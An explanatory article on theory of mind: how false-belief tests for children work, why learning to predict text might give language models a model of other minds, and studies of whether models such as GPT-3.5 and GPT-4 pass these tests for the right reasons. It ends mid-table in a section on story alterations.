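# Theory of Mind in AI Systems: Whether It Emerges from Learning, and Whether a Model Can Tell That Its Own Output Is Failing

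## What is a theory of mind, and how is it tested?

A theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. For example, someone who sees a colleague patting his pockets beside a locked door uses a theory of mind to conclude that he wants to get in and thinks he has the key. Psychologists have studied the ability in chimpanzees since the 1970s and in children since the early 1980s. In the 2020s researchers began to give the same tests to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. That training objective does not explicitly include reasoning about minds, so a model that passes raises the question of where the ability came from and whether it extends, for instance, to working out what a reader will like and noticing when a piece of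 work falls short.

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and ...". They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because the system of inferences yields predictions about what others will do. The states they list include purpose, which they thought people attribute most widely, as well as knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. One of their examples is "Paul knows that I don't like roses".

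Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, and after each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she understood what the actor wanted, but they conceded that the experiment could not rule out simpler explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it, or she might have picked what she would have done in the actor's place.

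### Why the tests use false beliefs

Several commentators on the chimpanzee paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a deeper problem, which Bloom and German (2000) recount in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose A knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees B searching for food. A can predict that B will go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what B believes. A prediction based on where the chocolate is will differ from one based on where B thinks it is only when B is wrong.

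In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner based a test for children on this reasoning. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) quotes their story about a boy named Maxi, who puts chocolate in the blue cupboard with his mother. While he is at the playground, his mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. The child hearing the story is asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know that the chocolate has moved, even though the child does. A false-belief task is any test of this form, which asks what someone will think or do when they hold a belief that the test-taker knows is wrong.

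None of the children aged three to four answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, children had to answer correctly in both of two stories to be counted as correct. A child guessing between two places would do so a quarter of the time, so a score of zero suggests a systematic error. The youngest children expect Maxi to look where the chocolate really is. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of cases.

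Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and dated the change more precisely. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They were right half the time at 44 months and reliably better than chance from 48 months. Wellman and colleagues modelled the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as a linear function of age. They found that the odds multiply by 2.94 each year, which takes a group from 50% correct at 44 months to about 75% at 56 months. Results did not differ significantly between asking where Maxi would look, what he would think and what he would say.

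The best-known version uses two dolls. In Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith's *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that a child who answers wrongly about Sally hasn't just lost track of the marble. All 61 children got both of these questions right. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did.

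### The true-belief control

A test-taker could pass Maxi's story by always naming the cupboard where the chocolate started. The remedy is a second story with one change: Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate. He now knows the truth, and the right answer flips from blue to green. This is the true-belief control. Simple rules come out differently on the pair:

| Rule for answering | Maxi is away (right answer: blue) | Maxi watches (right answer: green) |
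|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the chocolate is now | Green: wrong | Green: right |
| Name the place where the chocolate was first | Blue: right | Blue: wrong |
| Name the place where Maxi last saw it | Blue: right | Green: right |

Psychologists first used the true-belief control to show that three-year-olds who fail the false-belief story can cope with the length and wording of such stories, as Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür explain in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (2020). Three-year-olds do pass the control. When researchers later gave it to older children, they found that, oddly, children begin to fail it from about age four, as they begin to pass the false-belief story. Children solve both only at eight to ten.

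One explanation is that four-year-olds rely on a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives the right answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. They may assume that a person who saw everything will succeed and anyone else will go wrong. With two cupboards, there is only one wrong place to point to, so this rule gives the right answer. Medical Xpress (2021) reported an experiment that added a third, empty box to Maxi's story, and young children split evenly between the two boxes without the chocolate, as the shortcut predicts. The Sally–Anne results don't fit this explanation well, because the second Sally–Anne trial also offered three places, and the 23 preschoolers who passed both trials picked the right one.

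Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür favour another explanation, that older children suspect a trick because the question about a true belief is so trivial. In seven experiments with four- to seven-year-olds, they varied the features that might make the question puzzling. The failures disappeared when the test had no spoken questions and, under some conditions, when the experimenter announced beforehand that some questions were meant for much younger children. They persisted when the person asking did not know the answer, and when Maxi's counterpart changed her mind during the story. The results are evidence against a fixed lack of understanding, but they do not show which feature of the question misleads children. In tests of machines, too, a wrong answer on the control question can come from how the test-taker reads it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that even adults find the true-belief stories somewhat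 harder than the false-belief ones.

### What the task leaves out

Maxi's belief is about chocolate, which makes it a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Suppose that Maxi watches through the window as his mother moves the chocolate, and she doesn't know he saw her. She expects him to look in the blue cupboard, but he would go to the green one. To work out what she expects, one must distinguish where the chocolate is, where Maxi thinks it is, and where his mother thinks he thinks it is. Children typically manage this about two years after they pass the first-order task. Premack and Woodruff had already considered longer chains ("Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win") and suggested that people are comfortable with up to about four steps.

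People also attribute more than beliefs to one another. The entry on theory of mind in OECS, the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, describes a graded set of tasks that children in North America and Europe master in a consistent order. They first grasp that two people can want different things, then that two people can believe different things, then that a person can be ignorant of a fact, then that a person can hold a false belief, and finally that someone can feel one emotion and show another. Children in China, Japan and Singapore grasp ignorance before differences of belief. Conversation seems to matter a good deal. Deaf children of hearing parents, who miss much of the talk about what people think and feel, have often reached the same milestones only in adolescence.

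So a perfect score on Maxi's story doesn't show whether the test-taker can tell what Maxi would enjoy, or that he is hiding his disappointment. This is one of Bloom and German's two reasons for abandoning the task as a test of theory of mind. They point out that two-year-olds name and gesture toward an out-of-reach toy more often if their parent was absent when it was put on the shelf. These children adjust to what the parent knows, years before they pass a false-belief task. Bloom and German's other reason is that passing requires abilities besides theory of mind. The child must follow two characters, remember two places and understand that "where will she look" does not mean "where should she look". They concluded that failure may reveal little, while success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be a major finding. The same is not true of success by a language model, because its training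 text may contain the stories in the test.

### Three claims about a machine

Someone who says that a language model has a theory of mind may be making any of three claims, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

False-belief stories and their controls directly test the behavioural claim that the model answers as a mind-reader would. They cannot show how the model arrives at its answers, because a model could pass both stories by following the last rule in the table above, which involves no notion of belief. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) likewise points out that a test-taker can answer correctly about Sally using only the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

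The representational claim is that something inside the model stands for what other people believe. To test it, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. *CoSToM* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that if a model understands a social scene, its activations must encode the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people in it. One copy of the model reads a dialogue, and the researchers transfer one layer's activations into another copy, which must answer questions about the speakers from those activations alone. High accuracy means the layer carries the information. A simpler tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. Either method can detect information that the model never uses when it answers.

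The most demanding claim is the causal one, that the model has a consistent account of how mental states produce behaviour. The account must work in several directions. If Maxi wants chocolate and believes it is in the blue cupboard, the model should predict that he will go there. If he wants chocolate and goes straight to the green cupboard, the model should infer that he must have learned of the move. The account must also carry over from one setting to another. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tests this by giving a model an action and some of the mental states behind it, asking for the missing one, and comparing the answers across two invented settings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was consistent about beliefs but not about mental states as a whole.

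The persuasion paper makes a related distinction between associative theory of mind, which maps cues about a person's mental state to what they will probably do, and causal theory of mind, which treats the mental state as the cause of what they do. The difference shows when someone wants to change another person's behavior. Anyone who understands that Maxi goes to the blue cupboard because of what he believes can see that telling him about the move will make him go to the green one. Premack and Woodruff had faced the same choice between explanations with Sarah. They granted that association may be enough in familiar situations, and expected the difference to appear in novel ones.

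### How a language model learns, and how a test reads its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the token that actually followed more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. This reduces the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). The result is a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained specifically to answer requests.

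Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape the model's answers. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. In tuning on human preferences, developers raise the probability of responses that people preferred over alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and training favors those that score higher, for instance because a program has confirmed a mathematical answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers use different combinations of these methods. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study, the instruction-following version of K2-V2 had only instruction tuning, while OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 had all three.

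The simplest way to test a chatbot is to ask it the question and read the reply. Kouwenhoven and colleagues instead read the answer from the probabilities, which also works on a base model. They give the model the story and an unfinished sentence, such as "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the …", and compute the probability of each of the two location words as the next word. The more probable word counts as the answer. In the false-belief story the model is right if

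*p*(start location | story) > *p*(end location | story),

and in the true-belief control it is right if the inequality runs the other way. If "blue" had a probability of 0.30 and "green" one of 0.10, the answer would be "blue", whatever the remaining 0.60 went to. Because some words consist of several tokens, the researchers correct the calculation so that it measures the whole word.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues took their stories from a set that Trott and colleagues published in 2023. The set has twelve scenarios with sixteen versions each, making 192 stories. Half the versions are true-belief controls. The final sentence refers either to what the character thinks or only to what she does ("goes to get the book from the …"). The order in which the story mentions the two locations also varies, so a model cannot succeed by always repeating the last one. People answered 83% of the false-belief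 versions correctly, so it is more useful to compare a model's score with 83% than with 100%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and did not find the stories there.

### Two senses of "emerge"

Writers on AI often say that theory of mind has "emerged" in language models, which can mean two things. One is that the ability is a side effect of learning, meaning that the training objective did not name or directly reward it. The other is that the ability appeared suddenly, with performance near chance in smaller models and rising sharply past some size or amount of training. Neither implies the other. A model might get gradually better at false-belief stories as it grows without ever being trained on them, while one trained directly on arithmetic might stay at chance for a long time and then improve within a short stretch of training. Researchers dispute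 how many of the reported jumps are real and how many come from the way tests are scored.

Calling an ability a side effect of training means that the objective did not target it, though the training text may still have contained examples of it. The Maxi and Sally stories, for instance, appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model can learn them while it learns to predict text. In post-training, a developer who rewards helpful answers may also indirectly reward attention to what the user knows and wants. The side-effect claim is therefore easiest to test on a base model, with stories that were not in its training data.

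## Why might learning to predict people produce a model of their minds?

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and much of it is about people. What a writer says next, or what a character in a story does next, depends partly on what that person believes and wants. A model that could work out those beliefs and goals from the text so far should therefore predict the following words better than one that couldn't. This is the main reason to expect theory of mind as a side effect of pretraining.

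### The prediction argument

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from a simple account of how people produce text. Based on beliefs *B* and desires *D*, a person forms an intention *I* to communicate something, which leads to an utterance *U*. The training data contain only the utterances, but the beginning of a document is evidence about the person who wrote it. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model needs to infer something about what else a person with this belief is likely to think, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

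Andreas claims that the language models of the time sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and of other people the text mentions. Andreas also claims that these representations affect which words the model predicts. Both claims could be true of a model that has no consistent account of how mental states produce behaviour.

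Andreas illustrates his claims with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote which. After five tokens of a new article, a probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to its average for the first type of author, it wrote propositions of that type 89% of the time. The network had learned that some articles are consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

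The experiment counters the common objection that a model cannot learn coherent beliefs from contradictory text. It is weaker evidence that a model represents minds, because an author's beliefs in the experiment are just a list of the sentences he might write. A network that had only learned which sentences occur together would give the same results.

The examples that Andreas takes from real text have a related weakness. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 neurons predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In 2021 Li and colleagues read the state of objects from the activations of language models processing laboratory instructions and text adventures. After they edited the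 representation of a full beaker to make it empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas counts this as a representation of belief. But in such texts the narrator's belief about the beaker matches its actual state, and psychologists invented the false-belief task to separate the two. Andreas himself describes the findings as narrow slices of beliefs, desires and intentions, useful for specific tasks.

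More recent models show something similar for intentions. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages whose sender, such as someone sharing a finished project, wants either recognition or an evaluation. A linear probe on the activations of six models could distinguish the two, and it also worked on base models, which suggests that pretraining is enough to produce the representation. Having the representation does not ensure that a model acts on it, since three of the six responded to the literal message by default.

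### How strong is the training signal?

How much a model gains from tracking beliefs depends on how often they make a difference to the next word. Take Maxi's story, continued with "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the …", where the next word in the text is "blue". Suppose that a model that tracks what Maxi believes gives "blue" a probability of 0.9, while one that tracks only where the chocolate is gives it 0.1. The loss on a word is −ln *p*, in units called nats, so the two models incur losses of

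−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 nats.

The difference of about 2.2 nats is large for a single word. But if only one word in 10,000 is like this, tracking beliefs would lower the average loss by about 0.0002 nats per token. For a model with an average loss of 2 nats per token, that would be an improvement of about 0.01%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the signal is real but weak. At this rate, a trillion tokens of text would still contain 100 million such words. Training also makes larger corrections where the model was further off. The correction to the right word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. This is 0.9 for the model that tracks only the facts and 0.1 for the model that tracks beliefs. An author's opinions and aims affect many more words than a character's mistake about a cupboard, so the gain from modelling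 people in general is probably larger than the gain from tracking false beliefs alone.

The main objection is that a shortcut may earn most of the same gain more cheaply. Writers seldom bother to report what someone thinks when it is obviously true. Suppose, then, that the character is wrong in 90% of the passages that contain a sentence like the one about Maxi. A model could simply learn to name the other place whenever it reads "thinks". If each model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, the losses in nats are:

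| What the model goes by | Character is wrong (90%) | Character is right (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is | 2.303 | 0.105 | 2.083 |
| The word "thinks" | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| What the character believes | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The shortcut gets eight-ninths of the gain without tracking what the character saw. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can improve by only another 0.22 nats on such words, or 0.00002 nats per token, so the remaining incentive to track beliefs is about a tenth of what it was. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that real models have learned an association of this kind, because the word "thinks" improves their performance on false-belief stories and worsens it on the true-belief controls.

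Learning to predict people leads a model to track beliefs only to the extent that simpler patterns fail. Experiments that train models directly on theory-of-mind tests support this. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters improved dramatically on the tests it was trained on but not on new ones. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports more success with reinforcement learning, but only on data without easy shortcuts.

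Andreas raises a difficulty separate from shortcuts, which is that an author's intention is a hidden variable, and methods that learn hidden variables from raw data often settle on the wrong ones. Methods for learning grammar from unlabelled sentences had this problem, and as few as tens of labelled examples improved them greatly. He suggests that a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help language models in the same way.

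### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists have worked out how an observer could infer a mind from behaviour. A person who plans goes from beliefs and desires to an action. An observer can work backwards and ask which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible. This is called inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used it in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) to infer an agent's goal in a simple animated world, assuming that agents tend to act rationally given the constraints around them. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they proposed it as an account of how people understand actions, and in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) they extended it to infer beliefs and desires together. A later model by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017),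 also inferred what the person could perceive.

The inference follows Bayes' rule. For an action *A*,

*P*(*B*, *D* | *A*) = *P*(*A* | *B*, *D*) · *P*(*B*, *D*) / *P*(*A*).

*P*(*B*, *D*) is how likely the combination of belief and desire was before the action, and *P*(*A* | *B*, *D*) is how likely someone with that belief and desire would be to act this way. *P*(*A*) is the sum of the numerator over all combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

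The best-known experiments with this approach involve food trucks, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. A student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck toward a second parking lot, which she can't yet see. Her favourite food is either Korean or Mexican, and she either does or doesn't think there is a Mexican truck in the second lot. Before she passes the Korean truck, all four combinations are equally likely.

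| Favourite food | Expects a Mexican truck? | Probability before | Probability of walking past | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Yes | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Korean | No | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mexican | Yes | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Mexican | No | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

From one action, the observer has become 92% sure that she prefers Mexican food and 79% sure that she expects to find some. The calculation doesn't use the actual contents of the second lot. If the observer can see that the lot is empty, the observer should conclude that she probably holds a false belief, and predict that she will keep walking until she can see the lot and then turn back. Someone who considered only where the trucks are would have expected her to stop at the first one.

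A predictor of text faces the same problem, with words in place of steps. If text arises as Andreas describes, the right probability for the next word is

*p*(next word | text) = Σ *p*(next word | *B*, *D*, text) · *p*(*B*, *D* | text),

where the sum runs over the beliefs and desires the author might have. The formula says what a perfect predictor's answers would be, but a network can come close to those answers without calculating the terms on the right. That is the shortcut objection again, in mathematical form. One way around it is to build the inference in rather than hope that a network learns it, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines language models with inverse planning for this purpose.

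### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tested whether a network could learn to make such inferences from examples. They used artificial agents that moved around small grid mazes and collected objects. Their network, ToMnet, received recordings of an agent's behaviour in earlier mazes and its moves so far in the current one. One part of the network condensed the earlier behaviour into a few numbers describing the agent's character, and a second did the same for its current state of mind. A third part used both to predict the agent's next move, the objects it would collect and the squares it would visit. In the main experiments, the researchers gave ToMnet no descriptions of what any agent wanted or believed.

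In the simplest case, each agent moved at random, with its own fixed probability of going in each direction, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate the best possible predictions. ToMnet closely matched these predictions. Training on prediction alone therefore produced something close to Bayesian inference, though about agents that had no beliefs.

For the false-belief test, the researchers used agents that had a memory but could see only the five-by-five block of squares around them. Each agent preferred one of four objects but had to reach a star first. When the agent reached the star, there was a one-in-ten chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. An agent that saw the swap changed course, while one too far away to see it kept heading for the old location. ToMnet could see the whole maze, so, like a child who hears Maxi's story, it had information that the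 agent lacked.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others. In a maze version of the Sally–Anne test, each agent saw its favourite object and then walked away to a star. The researchers varied the distance to the star so that the objects were swapped either in or out of the agent's view, with the in-view swaps serving as a true-belief control. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would go back if the swap was out of view, but not if it was in view.

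ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would still affect the agents slightly, so it may have used a shortcut in which the effect of a change fades with distance, instead of learning a sharp limit to what the agents could see. But when the researchers trained it on agents with windows of different sizes, it inferred from past behaviour how far each agent could see and adjusted its predictions, which a single rule about distance cannot explain. The results were much the same when training included no swaps, so ToMnet could not have memorised how agents react to one. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that the ability does not depend on a special feature of the network and can arise from watching competent agents alone.

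Later work has been more sceptical. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) tested a variant called ToMnet-N, which also predicted the agents' movements accurately. The researchers attributed this mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. This explanation does not apply to the original ToMnet, which succeeded even when trained without any swaps.

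ToMnet could predict what an agent with a false belief would do, but it couldn't output the belief itself. To get it to do so, the researchers had to train the agents to report where they thought each object was and then train ToMnet on those reports. The researchers doubted that this would work outside the laboratory, where an observer rarely has access to what others believe. Language models have more of this kind of training data, because stories and conversations are full of descriptions of what people think.

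A network trained on such statements may also generalize beyond them. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that a network trained to answer questions about what one character believes could also answer questions about what Oliver believes about Jack's belief, and even about beliefs nested three deep. But the network may not have understood nested beliefs. The 7-billion-parameter language model trained on theory-of-mind tests also did best on an unseen test of higher-order beliefs after training on lower-order ones, and its developers concluded that it had probably exploited a pattern in how the questions were built.

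### Learning among other agents

ToMnet only observed other agents, and its training directly rewarded correct predictions of their behaviour. An agent that has to work with others gets no such reward, but it may still do better if it understands them. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, using a version of the video game Overcooked in which two players prepare and serve soup. They trained a small network with a memory to play with partners who differed in how quickly they could do each job. The network's reward depended on the soup, with nothing extra for working out what the partner was good at, but the network could decide which job the partner did.

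At the start of a game, a probe did no better than chance at reading the partner's speeds from the network's memory. Its accuracy rose as the game went on, even with partners the network had never met. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one who had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered, and the network moved the new partner to the other job.

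The result depended on the network's control over who did which job. When the researchers removed that control, the network's memory held much less information about its partner's abilities, even less than that of a network trained with only one partner. A player who can't assign jobs has little use for knowing who is good at them. Pretraining is different because it directly rewards a language model for predicting authors it can't influence. In post-training, a model's answers can affect its reward, which makes it more like the player who assigns jobs.

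Variety among the other agents also matters. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Half of the time, an agent played another learning agent. Otherwise it played an opponent with a fixed strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from play what sort of opponent they had.

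To see what the agents had learned, Weis and colleagues first trained one only against fixed opponents. Within a single game, it identified its opponent's strategy and settled on the best reply. This made it exploitable, and a second agent trained against it learned to manipulate it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such exploiters met, each pushed the other toward cooperating until both did. Agents trained on the full mix of opponents also ended up cooperating. But agents ended up defecting if the researchers told them at the outset whom they were facing, or trained them only against another learner.

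Language models learn from a similar mixture, because their training text comes from many different authors and often doesn't say who they are. But both game experiments show something simpler than theory of mind. The Overcooked player tracked how fast its partner was, and the prisoner's dilemma agents tracked how their opponents tended to respond. Neither game required them to represent another player's false belief.

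### Language and mind-reading in children

If predicting text can teach a model about minds, language might also help children learn about them, and there is evidence that it does. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Milligan and colleagues for links between children's performance on false-belief tasks and their command of negation, verbs such as "think", and sentences embedded in other sentences. Embedding may matter because it lets a child state a false belief without endorsing it. For example, "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" can be true even if the chocolate is not there. The late development of theory of mind in deaf children with hearing parents is also consistent with language playing a role.

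In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and note that not all of it is causal. A child who talks more about minds may understand them better as a result, or may talk about them more because she already understands them.

Even a causal effect in children would be only an analogy for language models. Children learn to talk while they watch people's faces, follow where they look and try to get things from them. Andreas points out that a language model has none of this when it learns what words mean. Two-year-olds already adjust to what a parent has seen, so language may build on an ability that children have by other means, whereas a language model has to get everything from text. Trott and colleagues used models trained on text alone to estimate how much of human performance language could account for. None of the 41 models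 they tested fully accounted for people's sensitivity to what a character knows.

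## Do language models pass the tests, and for the right reasons?

Since early 2023, researchers have disagreed about what it means when a language model passes a false-belief task. Some take the scores as evidence of a new ability, while others have shown that small changes to a story can make the same model fail. The best models of 2025 answer the classic stories almost perfectly and also handle most of the changes that made earlier models fail. A few changes still cause errors, and it is unclear how much those failures involve reasoning about beliefs.

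### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's reply

In a February 2023 preprint, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested a series of language models on forty false-belief tasks. The best model, a November 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, solved 93% of them, which Kosinski compared with the performance of nine-year-old children. He suggested that the ability may have emerged spontaneously as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

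His tasks were of two kinds, with twenty of each. In one, an object moves while a character is away, as in Maxi's story. In the other, a character finds a closed container with the wrong label and has to guess what is inside. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reuses his tasks, explains that they need controls because a test-taker could pass simply by assuming that the character will make a mistake.

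Kosinski's 2024 journal article was much stricter. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote its forty tasks, according to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each false-belief story came with true-belief controls, such as one in which the character found the container open. Every story also had a reversed version that swapped the labels or locations. A model earned a point only if it answered every question about every version correctly, according to PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*. With sixteen questions per task, a model that guessed between two answers each time would solve, on average, one task in 65,536 (2¹⁶).

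Under these rules, the GPT-3.5 model that had scored 93% solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75%, and Kosinski compared it with six-year-olds. The equivalent age depends heavily on which children the model is compared with. On Wellman and colleagues' growth curve, 93% corresponds to about six years old and 75% to about four years and eight months. But GPT-4 faced a harsher standard than children in ordinary false-belief studies, who do not have to answer sixteen linked questions to earn a point.

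The best-known reply to the preprint, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), came within weeks. Ullman took one of Kosinski's container stories, in which Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. The bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate", and Sam reads the label. If the bag is opaque, she will believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 answered correctly. Ullman then made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate.

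Ullman's alteration works like a true-belief control because it removes the false belief but keeps nearly all the words of the original story. He made other changes with the same effect. In one story Sam cannot read the label, and in another she filled the bag herself. In a story like Maxi's, he put the object *on* a container instead of *in* it, so anyone entering the room would see it. He also asked about the person who had moved the object, who knows where it is. GPT-3.5 failed many of these versions after passing the originals.

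Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a pupil gets every sum in the textbook right but gets one wrong when the teacher changes a digit, the teacher will suspect that the pupil has memorised the answers. The argument's strength depends on whether memorisation is the only plausible cause of the failure, which later researchers have questioned.

### Stress tests and new stories

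Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested models more broadly in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Across six sets of tasks, the models showed some success but little robustness. For example, ChatGPT passed a false-belief story about a ring moved between two boxes but failed its easier true-belief control. The researchers attributed this to the model's exposure to the Sally–Anne story.

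*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) was the largest early study to compare models with adults. Strachan and colleagues gave several kinds of test to OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama 2 models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs, as IEEE Spectrum reported. It scored higher than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, a test in which the test-taker must explain why characters say things that are not literally true. It did worse than people only on recognising a faux pas.

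In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without knowing it, for instance by mocking a vase in front of the person who bought it. The question is whether the speaker knew, and the right answer is always no. Llama 2 outscored people on this test, but its advantage was probably illusory. When researchers changed the stories to vary how likely it was that the speaker knew, Llama 2 tended to attribute ignorance whatever the story said. GPT-4 scored low even though it could work out that the speaker probably did not know, because it did not commit to that conclusion.

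Critics of such results also point to possible contamination, meaning that the test, or something very like it, was in the training data. Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4 had probably seen many published theory-of-mind tasks. A common remedy is to write new tasks, as Chen and colleagues did in 2024 for a benchmark called ToMBench. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on it. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), by van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, used rewritten versions of standard tests and found that the best GPT models often outperformed children aged seven to ten.

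A program can also generate new stories in large numbers. ExploreToM, which Sclar and colleagues built in 2024, searches through possible sequences of events for stories that a given model is likely to get wrong. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of that year, scored as low as 9% on its story sets, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters as low as 0%. Because the program looks for failures, these scores show how badly a model can do but are weak evidence of how it does on a typical story.

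Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, generated stories and asked models both what the characters believe and questions that require tracking events but not anyone's mental states. Most models did better on the questions about events, so the length or complexity of the stories cannot explain all of their difficulty with beliefs. Larger models did not always do better, and questions about a character's goals were the hardest.

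Rewording a test story removes only one kind of contamination. A model that has read thousands of discussions of Sally and Anne may have learned the story's structure, and so give the expected answer whatever the names, objects and containers are. A new story with the same structure won't reveal this, but one with an altered structure may.

### Alterations and written reasoning

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested alterations systematically in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven scenarios and altered them in up to ten ways, five of which came from Ullman, producing 1,088 questions. They tested six openly available models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 and Mixtral. Each model answered the questions once directly and once after writing down, sentence by sentence, what the character believed. The table shows the six models' average percentage of correct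 answers for some of the alterations.

| Version of the story | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| The container is transparent | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| "On" in place of "in" | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| The belief follows from what someone likes | 37.6 | 25.5 |

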